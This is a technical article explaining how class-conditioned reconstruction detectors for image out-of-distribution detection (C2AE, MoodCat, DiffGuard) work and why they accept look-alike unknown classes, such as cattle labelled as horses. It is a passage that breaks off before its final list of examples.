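# Why reconstruction-based out-of-distribution detectors fail on semantically similar classes

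## What these detectors do and how they are judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that fall outside the kind of data a machine-learning model was trained on. In image classification, these are mostly images of things that belong to none of the training classes. One family of detectors, called reconstruction-based, uses a generative model to produce a new version of the test image and treats a large difference between the two versions as evidence that the image is OOD. These detectors often fail on unknown classes that look like known ones.

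### A classifier has no output for "none of these"

A standard image classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into one probability per known class. The probabilities add up to one, and the classifier predicts the most probable class. A classifier with ten classes therefore gives every image one of ten labels, even if the image belongs to none of those classes.

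The design assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the training images, which is known as the closed-world assumption. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject the selfies, but it will label each one as a food. Low confidence is not a reliable warning, because such classifiers can assign images of unknown classes to known ones with high confidence.

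An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each image $x$ a score $S(x)$, which is higher the more the image looks OOD. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold, the detector flags the image as OOD. Otherwise it treats the image as in-distribution (ID) and keeps the classifier's label. A false acceptance is an OOD image that scores below $\lambda$.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark suite. Their reference is the distribution of image-label pairs in the training data. A second distribution is OOD relative to it if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some region of pairs holds more than $\delta$ of the second distribution's probability and less than any positive $\epsilon$ of the reference's. Loosely, the two distributions barely overlap. Their example is a car, which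 is OOD relative to a dataset of animals.

The definition of OOD applies to pairs of an image and its label, and each pair is either OOD or not. A picture of a cow labeled "cow" is OOD for a classifier with a horse class but no cattle class, even if the cow looks very much like a horse. The detector, however, has to classify the picture as OOD or not without receiving its label.

Images can also differ from the training data without belonging to a new class. This is called a covariate shift, and an example is a sketch in place of a photograph. In a semantic shift, the image shows something from a new class. In the survey's notation, a semantic shift means $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$, where $Y$ is the label, while a covariate shift changes the distribution of images $P(X)$ but not the labels. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. Most OOD detection research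 concerns semantic shift, as does open-set recognition, a related field that has its own benchmarks but studies essentially the same problem for image classifiers.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a more suspicious score than a random ID image, so random scoring gives 50%. Suppose higher scores are more suspicious, four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three OOD images score 2.5, 8 and 9. The OOD images at 8 and 9 each score higher than all four ID images, and the one at 2.5 scores higher than two of them. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 ID-OOD pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 83%.

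A detector needs a threshold to operate, but AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular one. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass, so lower is better. If 950 of 1,000 ID images score below the threshold, and 300 of 1,000 OOD images do too, FPR95 is 30%.

Papers use the name FPR95 for two different measures. The version above treats ID as the positive class, as does *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking* (Yang, Gao and Xu). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

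FPR95 and AUROC, as defined here, both average over the unknown classes in the test set. Suppose the 1,000 OOD images come from ten classes, 100 images each, and the detector rejects every image from nine of them and accepts every image from the tenth. FPR95 is then 10%, which looks excellent even though the detector is useless on one class. Similarly, if AUROC is 98% on nine of the classes and 50% (chance) on the tenth, the overall AUROC is 93.2%.

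### The reconstruction assumption

The older redrawing detectors use an autoencoder, a network in two halves. An encoder $f$ compresses the image into a short code, and a decoder $g$ rebuilds the image from the code. The score is the squared difference between input and output,

$$S(x) = \|x - g(f(x))\|_2^2.$$

Training on ID images lowers the reconstruction error for ID images. The assumption is that the error stays high for everything else, because a short code has room only for the features that ID images need. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, traces early evidence for this idea to Sakurada and Yairi in 2014. It says the idea is still widely used, but warns that expressive autoencoders sometimes reconstruct OOD inputs with low error.

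In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained autoencoders on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using one digit at a time as the known class. A network trained only on zeros reconstructed some other digits with less error than it made on at least 48% of the test zeros, so any error threshold that rejects those digits also rejects those zeros.

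How well reconstruction error worked depended on which digit was the known class. With 1 as the known class, it gave an AUROC of 0.999. With 8, it gave 0.778 even at the code length that suited the method best, and a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 99.8% of the other. One plausible reason is that a network able to draw an 8, unlike one that draws only 1s, has most of the strokes it needs for other digits.

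Denouden and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The short code confines the decoder's output to a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Training images lie close to this surface, but it extends well beyond them, so the detector reconstructs an OOD image almost intact if that image lies near the surface.

In the linear case the argument is a few lines of algebra. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, go through it for principal component analysis, which compresses data by keeping only the $d$ directions along which it varies most. Collect those directions as the columns of a matrix $V_d$. The reconstruction of an input $a$ is then $aV_dV_d^T$. Now pick any vector $c$ of length $d$ and set $a = cV_d^T$. Because $V_d^TV_d$ is the identity matrix,

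$$aV_dV_d^T = cV_d^TV_dV_d^T = cV_d^T = a,$$

and the error is exactly zero. Nothing limits the size of $c$, so $a$ can sit as far from the training data as one likes. A linear autoencoder at its optimum spans the same directions and inherits the problem.

For non-linear networks, Bouman and Heskes rely mainly on experiments. In one that bears directly on similar classes, they trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 0 and 1, compressing each image to a code of two numbers. They then searched the gap between the two clusters of codes and found a point that decodes to a blend of a 0 and a 1. The network reconstructs this blend with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed real digit. The blend is a constructed image, and the effect appeared only for some random seeds and choices of digits, so the experiment doesn't give a failure rate. It does show that an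 image combining known parts in an unfamiliar way can have a lower reconstruction error than any real training image.

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that reconstruction error is meaningful only if the test image's code falls inside the region that ID codes occupy and the decoder can turn any code in that region into an ID image. When the first condition fails, an OOD image can have no error at all. For example, an autoencoder without offset terms maps zeros to zeros, so it reproduces an all-black image perfectly. When both conditions hold, the autoencoder reconstructs an OOD image as some ID image, and the error measures the distance between the two. Zhou expects that error to grow as the OOD image gets further from the known data. By the same reasoning, it shrinks as the image gets closer, so similar unknown classes are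 harder to detect even when both conditions hold.

### Redrawing under a label

All of this was in view, at least in outline, before anyone conditioned the redrawing on a class. Bouman and Heskes list reports of well-redrawn anomalies going back to 2016, and the paper by Denouden and colleagues appeared four months before C2AE, the class-conditioned autoencoder of Oza and Patel (2019). MoodCat, from Yang, Gao and Xu, and DiffGuard, from Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), later built on the same idea with other generators. In its general form the recipe has four steps:

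1. The classifier $C$ assigns a label, $y = C(x)$.
2. A generator $G$ redraws the image as a member of that class, $x' = G(x, y)$.
3. A distance $d(x, x')$ measures how much the picture changed. It may compare pixels, perceptual features or the features of a classifier.
4. If $d(x, x') \geq \lambda$, the detector flags $x$ as OOD.

The generator has two inputs, and they can pull against each other. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the label tends to change the content of the picture towards its own meaning, while the image tends to keep the output as it was. For a horse with the label "horse" there is nothing to fight over, and $x'$ comes out close to $x$. For an apple that the classifier has called a frog, the generator has to put frog into the picture somewhere, and $d$ goes up. This conflict between what the image shows and the label used to redraw it is semantic mismatch. (A known-class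 image with the wrong label suffers from it too, so a detector of this kind will tend to reject some of the classifier's ordinary mistakes along with the OOD images.)

Autoencoder-based detectors assume that the network will reconstruct unfamiliar pictures badly, even though training improves the network. Gao and colleagues argue that conditional redrawing escapes this assumption. In one respect it does, because the generator can be arbitrarily good as long as its output matches the label it is given. But the method instead assumes that redrawing an unknown object under a known label changes the picture enough to notice.

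### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the CIFAR pair

Whether the change is big enough depends on the unknown classes, so benchmarks separate near-OOD images, which resemble the known classes, from far-OOD images, which don't. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, defines near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the ID data only in meaning, and far-OOD datasets as those that also differ plainly in style.

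These detectors are usually tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's page for the data. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 600 images each. Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton group these classes into 20 superclasses in *CIFAR-100 (Canadian Institute for Advanced Research)*, so every image has a "fine" label for its class and a "coarse" label for its superclass. The two datasets share no classes.

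When CIFAR-10 is the known data, Zhang and colleagues classify CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, both sets of small object photographs, as near-OOD. They classify handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same groups.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are hard to tell apart because they differ in little besides their classes. Both are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, and their images have the same resolution and mostly show single everyday objects. A detector therefore can't rely on differences in cropping or compression.

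Detectors do exploit such differences. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) noticed that about 15% of the Tiny ImageNet test images show objects that belong to CIFAR-10 classes, including six breeds of dog, yet the standard test counted them all as OOD. When they moved those images to the ID side, the FPR95 of ODIN, a detector that works from the classifier's outputs, rose from 0.46% to 55.0%, because its near-perfect score had come largely from telling the datasets apart.

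However, near-OOD images are sometimes easier to detect than far-OOD ones. *OODD* (2025) includes results for Energy, a common baseline that also scores the classifier's outputs without reconstructing the image. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Energy's AUROC is 87.58% on near-OOD images and 91.21% on far-OOD ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, its AUROC is higher on near-OOD images (80.91%) than on far-OOD ones (79.77%). ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to sort by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues assign datasets to the two groups by how badly existing detectors do on them, which makes the near-OOD group harder by construction.

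Detectors can also score well on the CIFAR pair as a whole. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) reports an AUROC of 98.30% on it, using a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. But the same paper identifies twelve pairs of individual classes on which a leading earlier method stayed below 90%, and the examples it names are look-alikes, such as deer and horse. A detector can have a very high average over 100 unknown classes and still do badly on a few of them.

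### When the unknown object shares parts with the known class

The classifier picks the known class that best fits the image, and the generator receives that class as its label $y$. For an unknown animal with four legs, a brown coat and a field behind it, the best fit may well be "horse", and the generator then leaves the legs, the coat and the field where they are. Yang, Gao and Xu assume that the meaning of any OOD image contradicts that of every ID image. This is true of the labels by definition, but $d(x, x')$ measures the difference between pictures, which can be small even when the labels contradict each other completely, as when a detector redraws cattle convincingly as a horse. The score therefore depends on how much the generator has to change, which may be little when the unknown object shares visible parts with the class that $y$ names.

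## Three class-conditioned detectors, step by step

C2AE, MoodCat and DiffGuard all reconstruct an image using a class label, then measure how much the image has changed. They differ in how the label guides the reconstruction and in whether training includes wrong labels. Both differences matter for an image such as cattle labelled "horse", where the label is wrong but close to the true class.

### C2AE: one redrawing for every known class

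Oza and Patel train C2AE in two stages. They first train an encoder $F$ and a classifier $C$ on the $k$ known classes in the ordinary way. Then they freeze both networks and train a decoder $G$ to reconstruct the image $X$ from the encoder's code, $z = F(X)$. Since both are frozen, the second stage can't reduce classification accuracy, but the decoder has only the information the encoder kept to tell the known classes apart.

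The label enters between the encoder and the decoder. C2AE represents label $j$ as a vector $l_j$ with $+1$ in position $j$ and $-1$ in the other $k-1$ positions. Two single-layer networks, $H_\gamma$ and $H_\beta$, turn this vector into multipliers $\gamma_j$ and offsets $\beta_j$, and the decoder receives

$$z_{l_j} = \gamma_j \odot z + \beta_j, \qquad \gamma_j = H_\gamma(l_j), \quad \beta_j = H_\beta(l_j),$$

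where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The technique goes by the name of feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). A label can amplify a feature, shrink it or cancel it, but it applies the same multipliers and offsets to every image.

If training used only correct labels, the decoder could learn to ignore them, since the code may already contain enough to rebuild the image. C2AE therefore trains on wrong labels as well. Each training image $X$ goes through the decoder twice: once under its own label, which gives $\hat X^{m}$ ($m$ for "match"), and once under a random wrong label, which gives $\hat X^{nm}$ ("non-match"). For one image, the two losses are sums of absolute pixel differences:

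$$\mathcal{L}^{m} = \|X - \hat X^{m}\|_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{nm} = \|W - \hat X^{nm}\|_1.$$

The target $W$ in the non-match loss is a training image from a different class than $X$. Training averages both losses over a batch and minimises $\alpha\mathcal{L}^{m} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}^{nm}$ with $\alpha = 0.9$, so reconstructing $X$ accurately under its correct label gets most of the weight.

Oza and Patel describe the non-match loss as training the decoder to reconstruct badly, but it rewards the decoder for producing a different picture, without directly rewarding a large error. The decoder's input doesn't identify which picture the training procedure has picked, so the output with the lowest expected loss is the pixel-by-pixel median of all the candidates, which is likely to be a blur. A horse under the label "ship" should then be reconstructed as a blur that looks little like the input.

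At test time, C2AE tries all $k$ known labels, whereas the general recipe uses only the predicted one. It encodes the image once, decodes it under each label, and keeps the smallest reconstruction error. If that error is below a threshold $\tau$, C2AE accepts the image. Suppose the known classes are horse, frog and ship, $\tau$ is 0.20, and a picture of cattle gives errors of 0.15, 0.34 and 0.41 under the three labels. C2AE accepts the picture even though cattle is not a known class, because a single error below $\tau$ is enough.

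C2AE gives an accepted image the label its classifier predicted, even if a different label gave the smallest reconstruction error. So it could accept an image because it reconstructs well under the label "horse", and then return the label "deer".

### A threshold from the tails

The threshold $\tau$ needs some idea of what errors on unknown classes look like, and C2AE has no unknown classes to learn from. Oza and Patel use wrongly labelled training images as a substitute. They collect the errors $r^{m}$ that training images produce under their own labels and the errors $r^{nm}$ that they produce under wrong ones, and choose

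$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\Big[(1-p_u)\,P(r^{m} > \tau) + p_u\,P(r^{nm} < \tau)\Big].$$

Here $p_u$ is the assumed share of unknown images at test time. The first term is the chance of rejecting a known image, and the second is the chance of accepting an unknown one.

The best $\tau$ lies where the two sets of errors overlap, among the largest match errors and the smallest non-match errors. Few training images fall there, so raw counts are unreliable. C2AE instead uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. For a large class of distributions, the values beyond a high enough cut-off approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve with one parameter for scale and one for shape. C2AE fits one such curve to the upper tail of the match errors and another to the lower tail of the non-match errors (after flipping their sign), then searches the overlap for the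 $\tau$ with the lowest combined error. This still requires a guess for $p_u$. In a face-recognition experiment, Oza and Patel based it on the number of unknown classes in the test, which wouldn't be known in deployment.

C2AE's threshold is reliable only if known images paired with wrong labels produce errors like those of unknown images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the histograms of match and non-match errors from training look much like those of known and unknown digits at test time. But C2AE picks its wrong labels at random, and a random wrong label is usually a very poor fit. For a CIFAR-10 horse, six or seven of the nine wrong labels (airplane, ship, frog and so on) have little in common with a horse. An unknown animal will often fit one of the ten labels much better. For such classes, the non-match errors are probably too high, which makes the threshold too lenient.

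### MoodCat: redraw an image with parts missing

MoodCat returns to the general recipe and redraws the image once, under the predicted label. Yang and colleagues adapted it from a detector for adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them. That detector also redraws the image under the classifier's label. When an altered cat is labeled "ship", however, both the true class and the predicted class are in the training data. Yang and colleagues added a mask and their own scorer to handle OOD images, which are harder because their true class is missing from the training data.

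The mask hides a random 10 to 30% of the image. Yang and colleagues argue that when an image and its label conflict, too much information from the image makes the generated image worse. Masking lets the generator fill the hidden area with content that matches the label. If the classifier correctly labels a bird, the generator can use the visible wing to fill in the rest correctly. If the classifier labels a car as a stop sign, the generator fills in something that belongs to a stop sign.

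At least 70% of the image stays visible, so detecting a similar class depends heavily on where the mask falls. If the mask covers a cow's head, the generator may draw a horse's head in its place, and the scorer might detect the difference. There is little difference to detect when the mask covers only grass, because the generator fills the gap with more grass.

The generator's encoder is small, with four convolutional layers, and compresses the masked image to 128 numbers (a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072). As in a variational autoencoder, it outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and a penalty keeps these codes close to a standard normal distribution. The decoder produces the image $x' = D(z, y)$ from the code $z$ and the label $y$. It uses the label through class-conditional batch normalization, in which it standardises its features and then rescales and shifts them by amounts that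 depend on $y$. This is similar to FiLM in C2AE, except that MoodCat applies it inside the decoder's layers.

In this design, the code supplies low-level features and the label supplies the meaning, but the training objective encourages this division only indirectly. The decoder receives the correct label, so the encoder doesn't need to use any of its 128 numbers to represent the class, though it still can. Four legs and a brown coat, for example, may well remain in the code as low-level features, even though they also help make a horse look like a horse.

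Unlike C2AE's decoder, MoodCat's generator trains only on correct labels, so what it draws under a wrong label depends on how it generalises. The generator's loss, which Yang and colleagues give in their appendix, combines two kinds of term. The first compares $x'$ with the original image using absolute and squared pixel differences and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The second comes from a discriminator, a separate network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, both as a whole and pixel by pixel.

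### MoodCat's scorer

Wrong labels come in when MoodCat learns to compare pictures. A binary classifier $C_b$ receives the original image, the redrawn one and the label, and outputs a number that should be high when the image and label belong together. For each training image $x$ with true label $y$, the generator makes one version under $y$ and another under a random wrong label $y'$. The classifier then minimises a hinge loss,

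$$\mathcal{L}_{C_b} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - C_b((x, x'_y), y)\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 + C_b((x, x'_{y'}), y')\big),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term vanishes once the matching pair scores at least 1, and the second once the mismatched pair scores $-1$ or lower. If a matching pair scores 0.4 and a mismatched pair $-1.3$, the loss is 0.6, all of it from the matching pair. The loss stops caring about pairs it already separates by a good margin, so training concentrates on the doubtful ones.

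MoodCat can supplement the classifier with LPIPS and DISTS, two general measures of how different two pictures look. Both compare the internal features of a pretrained network instead of raw pixels, and DISTS is designed to account for both texture and structure. Each scorer has its own threshold, and MoodCat rejects an image if any scorer flags it. If the thresholds stay fixed, adding a scorer can't increase false acceptances and may reduce them, but it may also cause MoodCat to reject more ID images.

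Like C2AE, MoodCat learns about mismatch from known-class images with random wrong labels, so most of its training mismatches are crude. Yang and colleagues offer an optional second source, unlabelled images from another dataset such as Tiny ImageNet. Some of these images may show known classes. To avoid training $C_b$ to reject the label "horse" for a real horse, they first use a classifier to give each image a provisional label, then draw the wrong label from all the others.

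This precaution has an awkward side effect. Suppose the unlabelled data includes a cow, and the classifier provisionally labels it "horse". The procedure will then redraw the cow as a frog or a ship, but never as a horse. The extra data thus leaves out the pairing that causes trouble at test time, when the classifier's favourite label is the one the generator gets. (The extra data does help on average, and it may still teach $C_b$ something about cows in general.)

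MoodCat takes little compute to run. According to Yang and colleagues, the encoder, decoder and binary classifier together have about 4.6 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for ResNet18, the small classifier they protect in most of their tests. Adding LPIPS and DISTS brings the total to about 34 million. MoodCat uses only the label from the protected classifier, so one trained detector can serve several classifiers with the same classes.

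### DiffGuard: into noise and back

MoodCat works on 32-by-32-pixel images, but Gao and colleagues considered it impractical for ImageNet because generators of its type are hard to train when the image and label they are given may conflict. DiffGuard avoids this problem by using a diffusion model already trained on the known classes.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. At step $t$, a noisy image $x_t$ is a mixture of a clean image and random noise, and $\alpha_t$, which falls as $t$ rises, sets the share of the clean image. The network estimates the noise as $\epsilon(x_t)$. Subtracting this estimate gives the model's current guess at the clean image,

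$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

To generate a picture from scratch, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffGuard needs a starting point that belongs to the test image, and it finds one by running the process backwards, a technique known as DDIM inversion:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat x_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon(x_t).$$

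This step is deterministic. Repeating it turns the test image into something like noise, and denoising with the same formula, with $t-1$ in place of $t+1$, approximately recovers the image. DiffGuard uses the predicted label only during denoising, so any large change in the image should come from the label, apart from inversion errors.

There are two standard ways to add a label. Classifier guidance takes a classifier's probability for the label, $p(y|x_t)$, and nudges the image in whichever direction raises it:

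$$\hat\epsilon(x_t) = \epsilon(x_t) - s\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t).$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the nudge. (Gao and colleagues print a plus sign before the gradient. Since the sampler subtracts the noise estimate, a positive $s$ needs the minus sign to move the image towards the label.) Classifier-free guidance needs a diffusion model that can estimate noise both with the label and without it, written $\bar\epsilon(x_t, y)$ and $\bar\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$. It takes the difference between the two estimates and scales it by $\omega$:

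$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t, y) = \bar\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega\big[\bar\epsilon(x_t, y) - \bar\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

The label has no effect when $\omega = 0$. At $\omega = 1$ the model uses the labelled estimate unchanged, and larger values increase the label's influence further.

### Too little guidance or too much

Gao and colleagues call the guidance scale $\omega$ a double-edged sword. At $\omega = 0$, inversion followed by denoising returns roughly the original picture, whether it shows a horse, a cow or a teapot. Small values of $\omega$ change little, so OOD images come back almost intact and the detector accepts them. Large values turn the teapot into something horse-like, but they also distort real horses. The bracket in the formula isn't zero even for a correctly labelled horse, presumably because it points towards horses as the model usually generates them, and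 a particular horse may be lying down or half out of the frame. Increasing $\omega$ amplifies that correction too.

A class activation map shows which regions of an image contributed most to the classifier's prediction. In its classifier-free version, DiffGuard applies label guidance only where activation is high and uses unguided denoising everywhere else. Gao and colleagues set the cut-off at about 0.2 on the map's scale. In a horse photograph, this protects the background from needless changes. In an OOD image, it forces the label's content onto the region the classifier relied on.

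This is less obviously helpful for a similar unknown class. If a classifier calls a cow a horse, the regions with high activation are likely to be those that look most like a horse, such as the legs and flank. DiffGuard would then concentrate its guidance on the regions that need the least change, and might leave unchanged the horns or udder that distinguish the cow from a horse. Gao and colleagues don't test this case separately.

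The classifier-guided version has a different problem, because it needs a classifier that works on noisy images. One trained for this purpose disagreed with the protected classifier, a ResNet50, on nearly 35% of ImageNet images, and guidance towards a label means little if the two classifiers disagree about the image. So DiffGuard uses the protected classifier for guidance and applies it to the estimated clean image $\hat x_0$ instead of the noisy $x_t$. The resulting gradients are weak and flat. Cutting random patches out of $\hat x_0$ before classifying it makes them sharper, and DiffGuard can add up the gradients from several cut-outs.

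Even so, no classifier can give useful directions once the image is mostly noise. DiffGuard therefore stops the inversion early, typically around step 600 of 1,000, when the partly noised image has drifted too far from the original by DISTS or by PSNR, a pixel-level measure of image quality. Stopping earlier keeps more of the original image but gives the label less control. A fixed stopping step would apply the same compromise to every image. Gao and colleagues noticed, however, that ImageNet images lose quality faster during inversion than images from their four OOD datasets. A single quality threshold therefore stops ID images sooner and preserves them better, while OOD images get noisier before inversion stops and come back more altered.

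Early stopping works only if OOD images degrade more slowly than in-distribution ones. Gao and colleagues show this empirically for whole datasets, but not for pairs of look-alike classes. If images of cattle and horses degrade at the same rate, early stopping treats them alike.

DiffGuard compares the two pictures without a trained scorer. On ImageNet it uses DISTS. On CIFAR-10 it sums the absolute differences between the protected classifier's raw outputs for the two pictures, because DISTS and LPIPS rely on features learned from ImageNet and may not suit such small images. Using the classifier's outputs is risky for look-alikes. If the classifier already mistakes the cow for a horse, redrawing the cow to look more like a horse may not change its outputs much.

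It's also slow. On one V100 graphics card, the classifier-guided version takes about 20 seconds per image and the classifier-free version takes about 1.9 seconds.

### Successors

Work since 2025 has kept the predicted class as an input but changed how the detector uses it. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trains a diffusion model on the classifier's internal features instead of images, and conditions it on the predicted label. The detector then estimates how likely the test image's features are for that class, without reconstructing the image.

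Mohammed (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Models as Generative Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, stays closer to C2AE. The detector is a diffusion model with two possible conditions, and it identifies OOD inputs by how the reconstruction error depends on the condition. During training, an extra "separation loss" pushes the error distributions apart, which is much the same purpose as C2AE's non-match loss.

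*Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to counterfeits. Its images are copy detection patterns, printed codes that are hard to copy exactly, and the known classes are two models of printer. A counterfeiter estimates the digital template behind a genuine print and prints the estimate, so every counterfeit closely resembles a known class. The detector tries both printer labels, keeps the one with the lower denoising error, then rebuilds the template from the scanned print and that label.

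This detector hides squares of the template in a checkerboard pattern and rebuilds them, then repeats the process with the other squares hidden. It measures the error only on the hidden squares in each pass, so copying visible pixels can't affect the score. MoodCat also hides part of the image, but it passes the complete picture to its scorer.

The counterfeits also show that a plausible label may reveal little by itself. Atoki and colleagues found that between 82% and 94% of each type of counterfeit got the label of the printer whose print the counterfeiter had copied. The fakes' labels were about as plausible as those of genuine prints, so detection had to depend on how well the model reproduced the template.

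### Reconstruction or conditional synthesis

Yang and colleagues say MoodCat performs "synthesis rather than reconstruction", and Gao and colleagues place DiffGuard in the same category. In a reconstruction detector, the generator tries to reproduce the input, whereas in a conditional synthesis detector it tries to produce an image of class $y$ using the input as a template. So even when the input is OOD, the generator has a task it was trained to do.

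Plain reconstruction has the same weakness with newer generators. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that a diffusion model trained only on ID images can reconstruct OOD images as well as ID ones, or better. C2AE is somewhere between the two descriptions, since its decoder is trained to reconstruct the input under the right label and to produce a different image under a wrong one.

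But when the label is right, both approaches should reproduce the input. A synthesis detector that turned one horse into a different, equally good horse would reject images from its own known classes. So MoodCat trains its generator with pixel-by-pixel losses against the original image, and DiffGuard uses inversion to recover it. Both generators have to stay close to the input unless the label conflicts with it.

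Both detectors therefore still need the input and output to look different when the label is wrong. Better drawing can't guarantee this, because even an ideal generator redrawing a cow as a horse would keep everything in the picture that a horse could have. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that DiffGuard sometimes fails even when it draws the label's content successfully, because the result still looks like the input. They suggest a more discerning similarity measure, which can help only if the two pictures differ in a way it can detect.

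MoodCat's binary classifier is a partial exception. It receives the original image and the label as well as the redrawn picture, so in principle it could learn to recognize that the original isn't a horse, however good the redrawing is. But training does little to teach it this. Every mismatched pair contains a picture redrawn under a wrong label, usually one for a very different class, and the classifier can identify most of these pairs from the visible difference between the two pictures.

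## Failures observed in single images and in applied use

In the appendix to their paper, Yang and colleagues published ten of MoodCat's mistakes. Five are CIFAR-100 images that MoodCat accepted as CIFAR-10 images, one of which shows cattle.

### Cattle redrawn as a horse

CIFAR-10 has a horse class but no cattle class, so any label the classifier gives this picture of cattle is wrong. The classifier labeled it "horse". MoodCat then masked part of the picture and redrew it under that label. The new image was of good quality and resembled the input, and the difference between them was too small for the scorer to reject the input.

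Yang and colleagues attribute the mistake to the redrawing. Cattle have legs and a tail that fit the label "horse" well, so the decoder could draw a convincing horse without changing much.

This is a reasonable reading of the pictures, but other steps could also be responsible. The mask may have missed the head and horns. The encoder's code may have held enough of the original animal for the decoder to reproduce it largely regardless of the label. Or the decoder may have made a visible change that the scorer failed to detect because it was trained mainly on crude mismatches. Telling these apart would require rerunning the image with a different mask, label or scorer, and the appendix has no such test for this image.

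The other four false acceptances, which MoodCat redrew as a frog, a dog and two ships, are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't name their true classes. The dog might be another case of shared parts, since CIFAR-100 has many four-legged mammals, including foxes and wolves. For the ships, the shared feature may be the background. CIFAR-100 has classes for whales, dolphins and the sea, and a generator can draw a ship without changing the water.

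Five examples also can't show how common such mistakes are, and Yang and colleagues don't describe how they chose them. When they trained MoodCat with extra unlabelled images, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 39.9%, which means it accepted about 4,000 of the 10,000 test images. Cattle with the label "horse" could account for dozens of those 4,000 or for just one (CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images of cattle).

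The remaining five mistakes are CIFAR-10 images that MoodCat rejected. One shows a blue frog and another an ostrich with its head down. Both belong to known classes but look unusual, and a generator that learned from ordinary frogs and birds presumably made them look more ordinary. In two more, labeled "ship" and "dog", the mask happened to cover the whole object, so the generator had little to work from. The last is labeled "airplane", but Yang and colleagues say even humans can hardly tell what it shows.

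The blue frog and the cattle together show why a better threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that a single score and threshold produced both mistakes. The cattle scored below the threshold and the frog didn't, so the frog looked more suspicious than the cattle. Any threshold low enough to reject the cattle therefore rejects the frog as well. (MoodCat can combine several scorers, and a second one might rank the two images correctly.)

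### Small differences and matching colours

DiffGuard makes similar mistakes on the larger photographs in ImageNet. *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* (Gao, 2023) gives two reasons why the detector accepts OOD images. Some unknown objects look like a known class, and others conflict with the label only in a small area of the picture. The published examples have the labels "sleeping bag", "thatched roof", "sea lion" and "slug".

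A small area of conflict can be hard to detect because DISTS, the similarity measure that DiffGuard uses on ImageNet, produces one number for the whole image. A large change in one corner can affect that number less than slight changes everywhere, and DiffGuard slightly changes even a correctly labelled image when it redraws it.

Gao mostly attributes DiffGuard's rejections of known images to the generator, which has trouble with objects photographed at an unusual scale and with classes that tend to be dark or a single colour, such as jellyfish and theatre curtains. Gao expects better generators to reduce these errors. They would probably do little for the false acceptances, which weren't caused by difficulty drawing the label's content.

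A detector can also accept an unknown image as known when the image shares no meaning with any known class. The evidence comes from a detector that reconstructs an image's features instead of its pixels, described in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). A pretrained network turns the image into 720 numbers, taken from five of its stages. Early stages respond to simple visual patterns and later ones to more complex content. The detector adds noise to these numbers, and a diffusion model trained only on features of known images removes it. A large difference between the original and reconstructed features counts as evidence that the image is OOD. The detector uses no class labels, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is between 85.6% and 87.5%, depending on which score it uses.

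Yang, Cheng and colleagues published three sets of mistakes with CIFAR-10 as the known data:

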